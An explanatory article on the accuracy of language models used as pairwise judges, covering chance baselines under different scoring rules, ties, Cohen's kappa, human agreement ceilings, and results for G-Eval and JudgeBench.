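# How reliable language models are as judges of pairs, and why some score close to chance

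## How language models judge pairs, and what chance accuracy means

In research on language models, a judge is a language model, or a model built from one, that evaluates texts. Often it reads an instruction and two responses, and chooses the better response. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 such pairs. In one simple pair, the instruction asks for the surface area of a cube whose side is 4. One response is "96". The other explains how to find the surface area of any cube and ends with the formula 6s², without calculating the number. The correct choice is "96", because that response does what the instruction asked. The plainest prompt in the study tells the judge to reply only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no explanation and no ties.

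Verdicts like this replace human ones, which are slow. Experts who compared pieces of professional work for *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable tasks, needed over an hour per comparison on average. Researchers can use a judge's verdicts to rank systems by how often each one wins, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) did in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Developers can have a judge pick the best of several responses to show a user. They also use judges in training, where the judge's preference serves as the reward for another model.

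All of these uses depend on how often the judge picks the better response. Published accuracies range from about chance, the score expected from random guessing, to above 90%. G-Eval, which has a general-purpose model rate one text at a time against written criteria, scores close to chance on some pairwise tests. Comparing accuracies across tests requires knowing the chance level for each, which isn't always 50%.

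### Kinds of judge

A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that has no training in judging and gets its instructions from the prompt. Zeng and colleagues treat the model and prompt together as the judge, which is sensible because the same model can do better or worse under different instructions. Depending on the prompt, the judge may give only a verdict or write an explanation first. With the widely used Arena-Hard prompt template, the judge writes its own answer to the question and then compares both responses with it.

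A fine-tuned judge is a language model with further training on examples of judgments, which can come from people or from a stronger model. PandaLM is a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters trained on crowdsourced human preferences, while JudgeLM was trained on verdicts from GPT-4. These judges still answer in words, so they can fail to give a usable answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested one fine-tuned judge on *JudgeBench*, a benchmark of 350 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response each. They could not extract a verdict in more than 200 of 700 attempts, for example when the judge replied "10/10".

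A scalar reward model gives each response a single number instead of writing a judgment, and the response with the larger number wins. Developers train it to do this on preference pairs. The number does not vary from run to run, so running the model ten times is no better than running it once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw this as a limitation in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* because they wanted a judge that improves with more computation.

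A generative reward model learns from preferences but writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues built one that writes a critique and gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10. It does this several times, and the response with the higher total wins. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to train a similar judge on 22,000 synthetic pairs, and experimented with a reward given only when the judge gets a pair right in both orders. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes generative reward models as conceptually aligned with using a language model as a judge, and much the same system can go by either name.

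### One text at a time, or two

In pointwise scoring, the judge rates each response alone, and the response with the higher score wins the pair. The order of the responses cannot affect the result because the judge rates them separately, and Whitehouse and colleagues call pointwise judges consistent for this reason. Scoring n responses also takes only n requests. However, Zheng and colleagues note that separate scores may miss a subtle difference between two particular responses, and that the scale may shift when the judge model changes.

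Another problem with whole-number scores is ties. A guesser that draws each score at random from 1 to 5 gives both responses the same score 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 40% if ties count as errors and 50% if they earn half a point. Real scores tend to bunch, which makes ties more common. A guesser that gives a 4 to 60% of texts, and a 3 or a 5 to 20% each, ties on 44% of pairs and scores only 28% when ties count as errors. A pointwise judge can therefore score well below 50% without favoring the wrong response.

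In pairwise comparison, the judge sees both responses at once, so it can look for the one detail that separates them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the task as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns a choice between them. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), the computation needed to compare n responses grows in proportion to n², while for pointwise scoring it grows in proportion to n. Ten responses make 45 pairs, which take 90 requests if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Many judges show position bias, a tendency to prefer the response in a given position regardless of its content. This bias is the main reason researchers have developed more than one way to score judges.

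### What a guesser scores

The simplest test shows the judge each pair once, with the two responses in random order, and allows no ties. The share of correct verdicts is the single-order accuracy. A judge that flips a coin scores 50%. So does a judge that always picks the first response, since the better response comes first half the time. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the better response comes first in every stored pair, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100% if the order were left unchanged. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) therefore shuffled the responses within each pair before testing general-purpose models on them in *Reliability without Validity*.

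Other tests show each pair twice, once in each order, and measure both-order accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both verdicts are correct. The coin-flipper has to guess correctly twice, so it scores ½ × ½ = 25%. The always-first judge scores 0%, because it picks a different response in each order and one of its verdicts is always wrong. Another judge might ignore the content but favour the first position, picking it with probability p. To get a pair right, it must say "first" when the better response comes first and "second" when it comes second, which happens with probability p(1 − p). That is 25% at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p rises to 1.

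When Tan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a prompt that asked only for a verdict, it picked the first response in 624 of 700 judgments. For a judge that picks the first response at that rate (p = 0.89) and can't tell which response is right, the formula gives an expected score of 9.7%. Mistral-7B scored close to that, at 7.43%.

Single-order and both-order accuracy have a simple relation when the judge can't call a tie. Every pair on which the judge contradicts itself contributes one correct verdict and one wrong one. So if a is the accuracy averaged over both orders, and f is the order flip rate (the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the swap), then

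both-order accuracy = a − f/2.

If a judge has 80% accuracy and picks a different item on 20% of pairs when the order is swapped, its both-order accuracy is 70%, which is 10 points lower. A judge that flips a coin picks a different item on half of all pairs, so the gap is 25 points. A judge that always picks the first item does so on every pair, and the gap is 50 points.

Ties change the sums again. If the judge may answer A, B or tie, and guesses each equally often, it matches the reference label 33.3% of the time in a single order. When both orders must be right it scores 1/9, or 11.1%. Tan and colleagues use a milder rule, which also accepts a pair if one verdict is correct and the other is a tie. Suppose a guesser calls a tie with probability t and otherwise picks either response with probability (1 − t)/2. Two correct verdicts have probability ((1 − t)/2)². One correct verdict and one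 tie can come in either sequence, so together they have probability 2 × t × (1 − t)/2 = t(1 − t). The guesser's score is therefore

((1 − t)/2)² + t(1 − t) = (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4.

Chance accuracy is 25% for a judge that never calls a tie (t = 0), rises to a maximum of 33.3% at t = 1/3, and falls to zero for a judge that calls everything a tie. PandaLM called 479 ties in 700 judgments. A guesser with the same mix of ties, preferences and unreadable replies would score about 17% under this rule. PandaLM scored 13.14%, which is far below 50% but only about 4 points below that guesser.

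When a judge must be right in both orders, it can still score 50% by guessing, but only if it picks the same response each time. A judge that always preferred the response with more commas would score 50%, provided the number of commas was unrelated to quality. The table shows the results for pairs with one better response.

| Scoring rule | New coin flip for each verdict | Always picks first place | Same arbitrary choice in both orders | A, B and tie equally often |
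|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Both orders correct | 25% | 0% | 50% | 11.1% |
| Both correct, or one correct and one tie | 25% | 0% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Contradiction earns half a point, no tie option | 50% | 50% | 50% | n/a |

The half-point rule in the last row comes from *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), where judges pick the best of several responses in a round-robin tournament. The rule brings chance accuracy back to 50% and gives a judge that always picks the first response the same score as one that guesses at random.

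Papers don't always specify which random guesser they use as a baseline. Tan and colleagues use 50%, although they score both orders. Prometheus2-7b, a fine-tuned judge, scores 34.86%, which is far below that baseline but about ten points above the 25% expected from a coin-flipper. The coin-flipper is the better comparison for a judge that often contradicts itself, and 50% is better for one that rarely does.

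Chance accuracy can differ even within a single table. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the same prompted judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 54.0% on RM-Bench, a test of sensitivity to small differences in content, and 32.3% on JudgeBench. They scored RM-Bench with each pair in one random order and JudgeBench with each pair in both orders, so chance accuracy is 50% on RM-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. The judge is therefore four points above chance on RM-Bench and seven above on JudgeBench, even though its raw score is lower on JudgeBench.

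A judge can also score below chance. Zeng and colleagues built part of LLMBar by discarding candidate pairs that judges based on ChatGPT mostly got right. On the remaining pairs, ChatGPT with the plainest prompt scored 32.0%, while guessing would average 50%. Guessing would almost never produce a score that low on hundreds of pairs, so the judge was responding to something in the texts, such as polish or length, that led it to choose the worse one.

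### Agreement beyond chance

When the reference is another rater's opinion, chance depends on the habits of both raters. Cohen's kappa allows for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected from two raters who keep their habits but choose independently of each other, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs of responses. The person prefers the first response in 80 pairs, the judge prefers it in 90, and they agree on 80 pairs. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.74)/(1 − 0.74) = 0.23. If both had chosen the first response half the time, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

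Agreement can remain high after correcting for chance. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, an automated grader and human raters gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 96.2% of the time. Chance agreement was 57.6%, and kappa was 0.911.

Kappa and raw agreement are only comparable if they describe the same pairs. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human votes, amounts to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large, because with three equally common labels p_e is one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.775. Their percentage excludes pairs that the human rater called a tie, but their kappa apparently includes them, so some of the drop probably reflects difficulty with ties. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a similar drop between human raters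 on the same benchmark, from raw agreement of 0.827 to 0.478 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that allows more than two raters. With two equally common labels, the same raw agreement would have given an alpha of roughly 0.65.

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used kappa in an early version of *Judging the Judges*, then switched to Scott's pi because of documented theoretical problems with kappa. Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from how often the two raters together use each label. There is a strong case for correcting for chance with either measure, because they found judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers but still gave a system an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one.

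### How far luck can move a score

A guesser's score on a finite test will usually differ from 50%. The standard error measures the typical size of this random deviation, and for an accuracy near 50% on n independent pairs it is 0.5/√n. On 350 pairs that is 2.7 percentage points, so about 19 in 20 guessers would score between 45% and 55%. On 1,800 pairs it is 1.2 points, and the range narrows to between 47.7% and 52.3%. A score of 54% is therefore compatible with guessing on the smaller test, but guessing would be very unlikely to produce it on the larger one. For a both-order score near 25%, the standard error is 0.43/√n, or 2.3 points on 350 pairs.

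These figures assume that the pairs are independent. Showing 350 pairs in both orders yields 700 verdicts, but the sample size is still 350. If several pairs share a question, the real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives, because a judge that misunderstands the question may get all of those pairs wrong.

### Close pairs

Even a very good judge will look like a guesser on some pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to turn pairwise results into rankings, shows why. It gives each item i a strength θ_i and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

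P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j)).

If two items are equally strong, each wins half the time. A difference of 0.2 in strength gives the stronger item a 55% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

A judge that knew every item's strength exactly and always picked the stronger one would agree with single human votes that follow the formula on 55% of pairs with a strength difference of 0.2, and on 95% of pairs with a difference of 3. A judge whose verdicts were as variable as the human votes would agree with them on 50.5% and 91% of those pairs. A test made up of close pairs (pairs whose items differ little in quality on the reference standard) can therefore bring almost any judge's score close to 50%, and readers can't tell why from the average score alone.

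In practice, language models change their verdicts more often on close pairs when the order of the texts is swapped. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), several models compared school texts that teachers had already rated for how easy they are to understand. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after a swap on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest rating differences, and on 96% in the quarter with the largest. Changed verdicts on close pairs also harm a final ranking less than one would expect from how many there are.

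Near-chance accuracy doesn't always mean that the two responses are close in quality, because a pair can be hard to judge even when they aren't. In JudgeBench, one response in each pair is correct and the other is wrong, so a fully competent judge would get every pair right. A judge that scores near chance there is missing differences that it could in principle have found.

### The human ceiling

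If the reference labels are human opinions, disagreement among the humans limits how high any judge can score. LLMBar excludes one pair from an older dataset whose instruction was to write a yes-or-no question. One response asked whether the reader had had lunch, and the other asked whether the reader had attended the meeting. The dataset listed the lunch question as better, which a model could not predict however skilled it was at judging.

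The ceiling on a judge's agreement with people is usually higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, so a judge can exceed that rate and still have room to improve. Zheng and colleagues explain this with three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three votes. No single verdict can match more of the votes than the majority verdict does, so the upper limit is the rate at which individual voters agree with their majority. For the first round of MT-Bench conversations, with ties left out, two human raters agreed 81% of the time and the limit was 90%. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 81%.

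Under simple assumptions, the rate at which raters agree gives an estimate of the highest accuracy a judge can reach. If every rater independently picks the better response with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a perfect judge agrees with each of them with probability q. At q = 0.9, these probabilities are 82% and 90%, very near the MT-Bench figures without ties. But raters don't err equally on all pairs. When two raters agree on 66% of two-way choices, a perfect judge would score 78% if the disagreement were spread evenly across pairs, but only 66% if raters chose at random on some pairs and all agreed on the rest.

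How often human raters agree, and so how high a judge can be expected to score, depends on the material. Zeng and colleagues kept only pairs with an objectively better response, and their expert annotators agreed on 94% of them. Thakur and colleagues found that individual raters matched the majority 98.5% of the time when judging short factual answers to trivia questions.

Like judges' scores, the human agreement rates used as ceilings should be compared with the matching random baseline. Zeng and colleagues cite the 63% human agreement on MT-Bench as low against a random baseline of 50%, but that 63% includes ties, and the original table gives its random baseline as 33%. With ties excluded, human agreement is 81% and the random baseline is 50%.

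Experts often disagree when they judge professional work. In *GDPval*, they agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated pairwise grader agreed with them 66% of the time. The grader was far from perfect agreement but only five percentage points below the experts. The 71% measures how often one expert agrees with another, so a judge that always sided with the majority of experts would probably score higher.

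## Direct tests of G-Eval and similar prompted judges

Most tests of G-Eval measure how well its scores correlate with human ratings, not how often it picks the better of two texts. The pairwise results range from chance to far above chance, depending heavily on the task and on the language model G-Eval runs on (its backbone).

### How G-Eval scores a text

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompted judge that scores one text at a time on one criterion. To rate the coherence of a news summary, for example, the user writes a short description of the task and a definition of coherence, with a scale from 1 to 5. The underlying language model uses these to write its own evaluation steps. In the paper's example, the steps are to read the article and identify its main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.

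The final prompt contains the description, the definition, the steps, the article and the summary, and ends with a form with a blank for the score. The form specifies "scores ONLY", so the model answers with a number and no explanation. Liu, Iter and colleagues call the steps a chain of thought, but the steps are general instructions and contain no reasoning about the particular summary.

Taking the model's number as the score causes two problems. One number, such as 3, often dominates, and models rarely give decimals even when the prompt requests them, so many texts tie. G-Eval therefore weights each possible score s_i by the probability p(s_i) that the model gives it:

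score = Σ p(s_i) × s_i

Suppose the model gives one summary a 3 with probability 0.3, a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.1. Its weighted score is 3.8. If the probabilities for another summary are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, its score is 4.2. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the weighted scores differ. The researchers could not get GPT-4's probabilities at the time, so they ran each prompt 20 times with random variation and averaged the answers. An average of 20 whole numbers moves in steps of 0.05, so ties are less common but still possible.

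The evidence is mixed on whether asking for a score alone is best. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings consistently agreed better with human ratings when it also had to explain its ratings. But *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement dropped slightly when ChatGPT gave its reasons before scoring stories. Its reasons were similar from story to story and mostly negative, which pushed the scores closer together.

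### From correlation to pair accuracy

The best-known result for G-Eval comes from SummEval, a dataset with human ratings of 16 machine-written summaries for each of 100 news articles. With GPT-4 as the backbone, the average Spearman correlation with the human ratings was 0.514 over four criteria. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, and runs from −1 for opposite orders through 0 for no relation to 1 for the same order. UniEval, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, reached 0.474, and G-Eval with GPT-3.5 reached 0.401. (The four GPT-4 correlations in the paper's table actually average 0.536, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

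Most of the result came from GPT-4 itself. When asked only for a score from 1 to 5, with no definition or steps, it still reached a correlation of 0.479. With the definition but without its self-written steps, it reached 0.500.

A correlation of 0.514 is easy to misread as 51.4% accuracy, which would be close to guessing. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is easier to translate because it counts pairs. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

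τ = (C − D) / (C + D), and pair accuracy = C / (C + D) = (1 + τ)/2.

A tau of 0 means 50% accuracy, and a tau of 0.2 means 60%. G-Eval's average tau on SummEval was 0.418 with GPT-4 and 0.320 with GPT-3.5, which correspond to about 71% and 66% accuracy. These figures average over easy and hard pairs, so a judge that got 55% of the hard half and 87% of the easy half right would also score 71%.

The conversion is only approximate here because human raters often give two summaries the same score. The usual version of tau for data with ties is tau-b, which divides C − D by the square root of the product of two counts: the pairs without a tie in the judge's scores and the pairs without a tie in the raters' scores. If the raters tied on a quarter of all pairs and G-Eval on none, a tau-b of 0.418 would mean 74% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

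Liu, Iter and colleagues also came close to a pairwise test when they used G-Eval with GPT-4 to score human-written and GPT-3.5 summaries of the same articles. The GPT-3.5 summaries got higher scores on average, even in the group where human raters preferred the human-written ones. That suggests a bias toward machine-written text, but the human preferences were a poor reference because the raters barely agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 is chance, so no judge could have matched individual raters much better than by guessing.

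### What tied scores do to accuracy

If a pointwise judge ties on a share t of pairs and gets a share a of the others right, and a coin flip settles each tie, then

accuracy = (1 − t) × a + t/2.

If a judge ties 40% of pairs and gets 70% of the rest right, it scores 62% when coin flips settle the ties, with 42 points from the pairs it separates and 20 from the coin flips. It would score 42% if ties counted as errors and 70% if the researcher left them out.

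Ties can also inflate tau. When Liu, Iter and colleagues used whole-number scores instead of weighted ones, GPT-4's Spearman correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.502, but its tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446. They attribute the rise to ties, which count neither for nor against the judge. In the 62% example, tau-b would be 0.31 if the human ratings had no ties. The conversion formula would turn that into 65.5%, which is higher than the 62% the judge gets when coin flips settle its ties.

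Ties are common in practice. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score two responses to each of 5,000 prompts, one that GPT-4 had preferred and one it had rejected. The table shows results for five of the models, using a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Preferred response scored higher | Tied | Accuracy with coin flips for ties | Accuracy on separated pairs |
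|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 71.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 61.6% | 74.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 20.6% | 60.3% | 50.8% | 51.9% |

Phi-4's score of 60.5% is low mainly because it ties so often. InternLM2.5 and Prometheus-v2 are close to 50% even on the pairs they don't tie on, so ties can't be the main reason for their low scores. The last column probably overstates what finer scores could achieve, since judges tend to tie on harder pairs. With G-Eval's probability weighting, Phi-4 scored 75% on a larger sample from the same dataset.

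### Pairwise tests of G-Eval

Two studies report pairwise accuracy for G-Eval itself. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on software engineering tasks, and *SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested it on FairEval, a set of paired chatbot responses. Girrbach and colleagues tested G-Eval's scoring rule on ten benchmarks, without the evaluation steps that the model writes for itself.

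| Test | Backbone | Possible verdicts | Chance level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, code translation | GPT-4o | 3 | 33.3% | 64.7% |
| G-Eval, code generation | GPT-4o | 3 | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| G-Eval, code summarization | GPT-4o | 3 | 33.3% | 34.3% |
| G-Eval, FairEval | GPT-4 | Unclear | 50% for two verdicts, 33.3% for three | 45% |
| Scoring rule only, ten benchmarks | Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 50% | 80% |
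| Scoring rule only, ten benchmarks | Phi-4 14B | 2 | 50% | 80% |
| Scoring rule only, ten benchmarks | Qwen3 14B | 2 | 50% | 64% |

G-Eval was clearly near chance on only one of three software tasks, and the FairEval figure is ambiguous, so these results don't show that G-Eval is near chance in general. They are also weak evidence of how it would perform with a current model, because none of the backbone models dates from 2026.

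For each software task, Wang and colleagues collected three responses to each of 50 instructions, which made 150 pairs, and showed every pair in both orders. Two people scored each response from 1 to 5. A pair counted as a tie if the two responses' average scores differed by less than 0.5, and about a third of the pairs were ties.

The researchers adapted G-Eval to pairs by asking for 20 verdicts on each pair. A verdict for one response counted as 1, a verdict for the other as −1 and a tie as 0. If the average was between −0.7 and 0.7, the final verdict was a tie. A response that won 16 votes to 4 would average 0.6, so even an 80% majority wasn't enough to win. They chose this threshold so that G-Eval would also call about a third of pairs ties.

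That choice probably helped G-Eval. Where a third of the correct answers are ties, a judge that never calls a tie can't score above about 67%. GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt and a single verdict scored 57.3% on translation, 49.3% on generation and 25.0% on summarization, 5 to 9 points below G-Eval on each task. Some of that gap may come from G-Eval's tie rate being closer to that of the correct answers, and not from better judgment.

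If the three labels are equally common, G-Eval's results correspond to kappas of 0.47 for translation, 0.32 for generation and 0.02 for summarization. A judge with the same kappas would score about 74%, 66% and 51% on a balanced two-way test.

The summarization result is one point above chance, and the standard error on 150 pairs is nearly four points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. None of the nine methods did well on this task. Prometheus, a fine-tuned judge, scored highest at 42.0%, but that score is likely to be partly luck because it is the best of nine.

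The two human evaluators' scores for the summaries had a tau of 0.63, equivalent to about 81% agreement on pairs, so unclear human preferences don't explain this failure. ROUGE-L, a simple measure of word overlap with a reference summary, had a tau of 0.35 with the human scores, while G-Eval's individual scores had only 0.17. Wang and colleagues point to the judge's preference for long explanations. In one case, GPT-4o with the ordinary prompt gave 5 out of 5 to a step-by-step account of a method. The human evaluators gave it 2.75 because the task called for a concise summary.

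G-Eval seems to have done better on these tasks when it scored responses individually. The taus for its individual scores convert to about 76% for translation, 73% for generation and 59% for summarization. These figures are not quite comparable with the pairwise results because they include pairs of responses to different instructions, which may be easier to rank.

The same study reports that G-Eval gave consistent verdicts after a swap on only 17.3% of the translation pairs, but that its accuracy was 64.7%. Both figures can't be right. At most one of two contradictory verdicts can be correct, so the accuracy over both orders could not exceed 17.3% + 82.7%/2 = 58.7%. The 17.3% figure may measure something other than consistency, and it isn't good evidence that G-Eval's verdicts are inconsistent.

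G-Eval's FairEval result, 45%, is its lowest figure that looks like a two-way accuracy. GPT-4 with repeated judgments in both orders scored 62.5% on the same data. But Daynauth and colleagues' results table doesn't show the number of pairs or whether the judge could call a tie. G-Eval's 45% would be 5 points below chance if the judge had two possible verdicts, and almost 12 points above chance if a tie was a third. With two verdicts and 100 pairs, random guessing would score 45% or lower nearly one time in five.

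Daynauth and colleagues also compared G-Eval's rankings of systems with human rankings on two tasks from a to-do list app. The Spearman correlation was 0.41 for daily pep talks and −0.55 for recommendations on organizing tasks. Adding the probability weighting changed these to 0.19 and −0.53. Such correlations can be very noisy because each system contributes only one point. With ten systems, for example, random rankings would give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.33. Most of the other automatic measures also had negative correlations on the recommendations, so the problem was not specific to G-Eval.

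Across the ten benchmarks, Phi-4 averaged 74% accuracy and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 76% with plain scores from 1 to 10 and random tie-breaking. Weighting the scores by probability raised both averages to 80%. Phi-4's accuracy ranged from 67% on MT-Bench to 92% on PreferenceBench, so the choice of benchmark affected its accuracy more than the weighting did.

Qwen3 14B fell from 74% to 64% on average. On the 620 pairs that Girrbach and colleagues took from JudgeBench, it scored 43% with weighted scores, more than three standard errors below chance, and 61% with plain scores. It reached 69% when the researchers asked it whether each response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The model could tell many of the responses apart, but its probabilities for the numbers 1 to 10 did not reflect that. G-Eval's scoring rule can therefore cause a near-chance result by itself, at least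 with some models.

### Weak backbones

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, ran G-Eval with four backbones. They report Spearman correlations, which have no exact conversion to pair accuracy. If the scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, however, a Spearman correlation ρ implies

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(2 sin(πρ/6)).

The table gives estimates of pair accuracy from this formula for two of their tests, one on the coherence of SummEval summaries and one on the informativeness of summaries from Newsroom, another news dataset.

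| Backbone | SummEval coherence, ρ | Estimated pair accuracy | Newsroom informativeness, ρ | Estimated pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.15 | 55% | −0.15 | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.25 | 58% | 0.24 | 58% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.30 | 60% | 0.45 | 65% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.45 | 65% | 0.57 | 70% |

On coherence, the correlation is 0.30 higher with the strongest backbone model than with the weakest. Using G-Eval instead of simply asking for a score never changed the correlation by more than 0.03. A near-chance result with a small backbone is therefore mostly due to the model, and any similar prompt would probably have produced it.

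A model's scores can also understate how well it can judge. Llama-2's correlation on informativeness was −0.15 when it scored summaries using G-Eval, but 0.37 when it compared them in pairs and a search algorithm combined its preferences into a ranking. GPT-4-turbo's correlation rose less, from 0.57 to 0.67.

A stronger underlying model doesn't improve G-Eval on every task. In the original tests on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations, G-Eval's average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.585 using GPT-3.5 and 0.588 using GPT-4. But when the task was to detect claims in XSum summaries that the source doesn't support, the Pearson correlation (how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line) was 0.211 using GPT-3.5 and 0.558 using GPT-4.

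The accuracy of other prompted judges also depends on the model. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) compares the scores that Llama models gave to exam answers with those of experts. The models with 1 and 3 billion parameters each ordered about 53% of pairs correctly, and the model with 70 billion ordered 69.5% correctly. When the models instead compared answers repeatedly in pairs, with a correction for bias, accuracy rose to 61.0%, 59.1% and 76.7%, respectively.

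Small models still do poorly in more recent tests. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B score 300 responses from a very small language model. Their scores had Spearman correlations of 0.258 and 0.303 with the average of nine human raters, or roughly 59% and 60% of pairs ordered as the raters ordered them. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low correlations. Random variation in the judges doesn't explain them either, since LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score three times for 97.3% of the responses. On a scale of 0 to 100, LLaMA-3-8B scored the responses an average of 23 points higher than the humans did.

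### Hard pairs

In an early study, Chen and colleagues found that direct comparison could be less accurate than scoring. They tested ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo) on OpenMEVA, which has human ratings of five machine-written stories for each of 200 openings. On 200 random pairs, they asked ChatGPT which story was better, allowing ties, and also had it score each story from 0 to 100. Tau-b with the human ratings was 0.197 for the comparisons and 0.362 for the scores, which corresponds to ordering roughly 60% and 68% of pairs as the human ratings did.

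Both methods improved as the difference in human ratings grew. For the comparisons, tau-b was 0.10 on hard pairs, 0.30 on medium pairs and 0.56 on easy pairs. For the scores, it was 0.17, 0.63 and 0.83. Pair accuracy rose from about 55% on hard pairs to 78% on easy pairs for the comparisons, and from about 58% to 91% for the scores. The whole test had only 200 pairs, so neither result on the hard pairs is clearly different from guessing.

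Chen and colleagues tried three more prompts to find out why the comparisons did so badly, and all three did worse than the first. In one, they put the question before the stories. In another, they asked which story was worse, and ChatGPT sometimes failed to choose the story it had rejected when asked which was better. In the third, they asked ChatGPT to reason before answering and took a vote over five answers. This produced more ties, and ChatGPT often concluded in its reasoning that the two stories were equally poor. The researchers suspect that the low quality of the stories made ChatGPT's choices unstable.

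In the same study, however, comparisons did better than scores on the easiest pairs of paraphrases, with a tau-b of 0.65 against 0.57. The OpenMEVA result seems to reflect an early model and weak stories rather than pairwise comparison in general.

Current models can also score near chance on hard pairs. In *Scientific Discovery under Validation Congestion via Multi-Fidelity Pairwise Rankings* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 compared molecules by properties such as solubility. Its accuracy was near chance when the two values were similar and rose to only 65% or 66% for the largest differences. The low accuracy even on distant pairs suggests that the model had trouble predicting the properties themselves. Judging molecules is a different task from judging text, but the result shows why Brocai and Becker want researchers to report accuracy separately for close and distant pairs.

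## Tests on pairs with a checkable right answer

In mathematics, programming and multiple-choice exams, a program can check which of two responses is correct, so a test of judges doesn't have to rely on human opinions. On JudgeBench, an established benchmark of this kind, GPT-4o scored close to 50% in 2024, and the best judges in a 2026 study scored above 95%. Much of that rise reflects better models, but the 2026 study also used a scoring rule that gives higher scores than the earlier one.

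### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan and colleagues drew on existing tests, using college-level exam questions for knowledge, puzzles for reasoning, competition problems for mathematics and contest tasks for coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. The researchers kept only the questions that had both correct and wrong answers, and paired one of each. The final set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

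The same model wrote both responses in a pair, so they tend to look alike, and a judge can't succeed by recognizing the style of a stronger model. Preferring the longer response doesn't help either, because the correct responses average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the incorrect ones 561.

The marking program sometimes rejects correct answers because of their formatting. On the exam questions, the model had to write its chosen letter five times, and the program rejected one correct answer because it ended in "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII". If that answer were paired with one marked correct, both would actually be correct. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini mark the answers too, and discarded any on which it disagreed with the program. The two markers agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers to the exam questions. Both check only the final choice, so a response marked correct may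 still contain faulty reasoning.

### Scores in the original study

The scores below follow Tan and colleagues' both-order rule, which also accepts one correct verdict and one tie.

| Judge | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | Prompted | 50.86% |
| GPT-4o, writes its own answer first | Prompted | 56.57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes its own answer first | Prompted | 64.29% |
| o3-mini at high effort, writes its own answer first | Prompted | 80.86% |
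| PandaLM | Fine-tuned | 13.14% |
| JudgeLM, Prometheus 2 and Auto-J (seven models) | Fine-tuned | 25.14% to 40.29% |
| Skywork critics (two models) | Fine-tuned | 53.43% and 57.43% |
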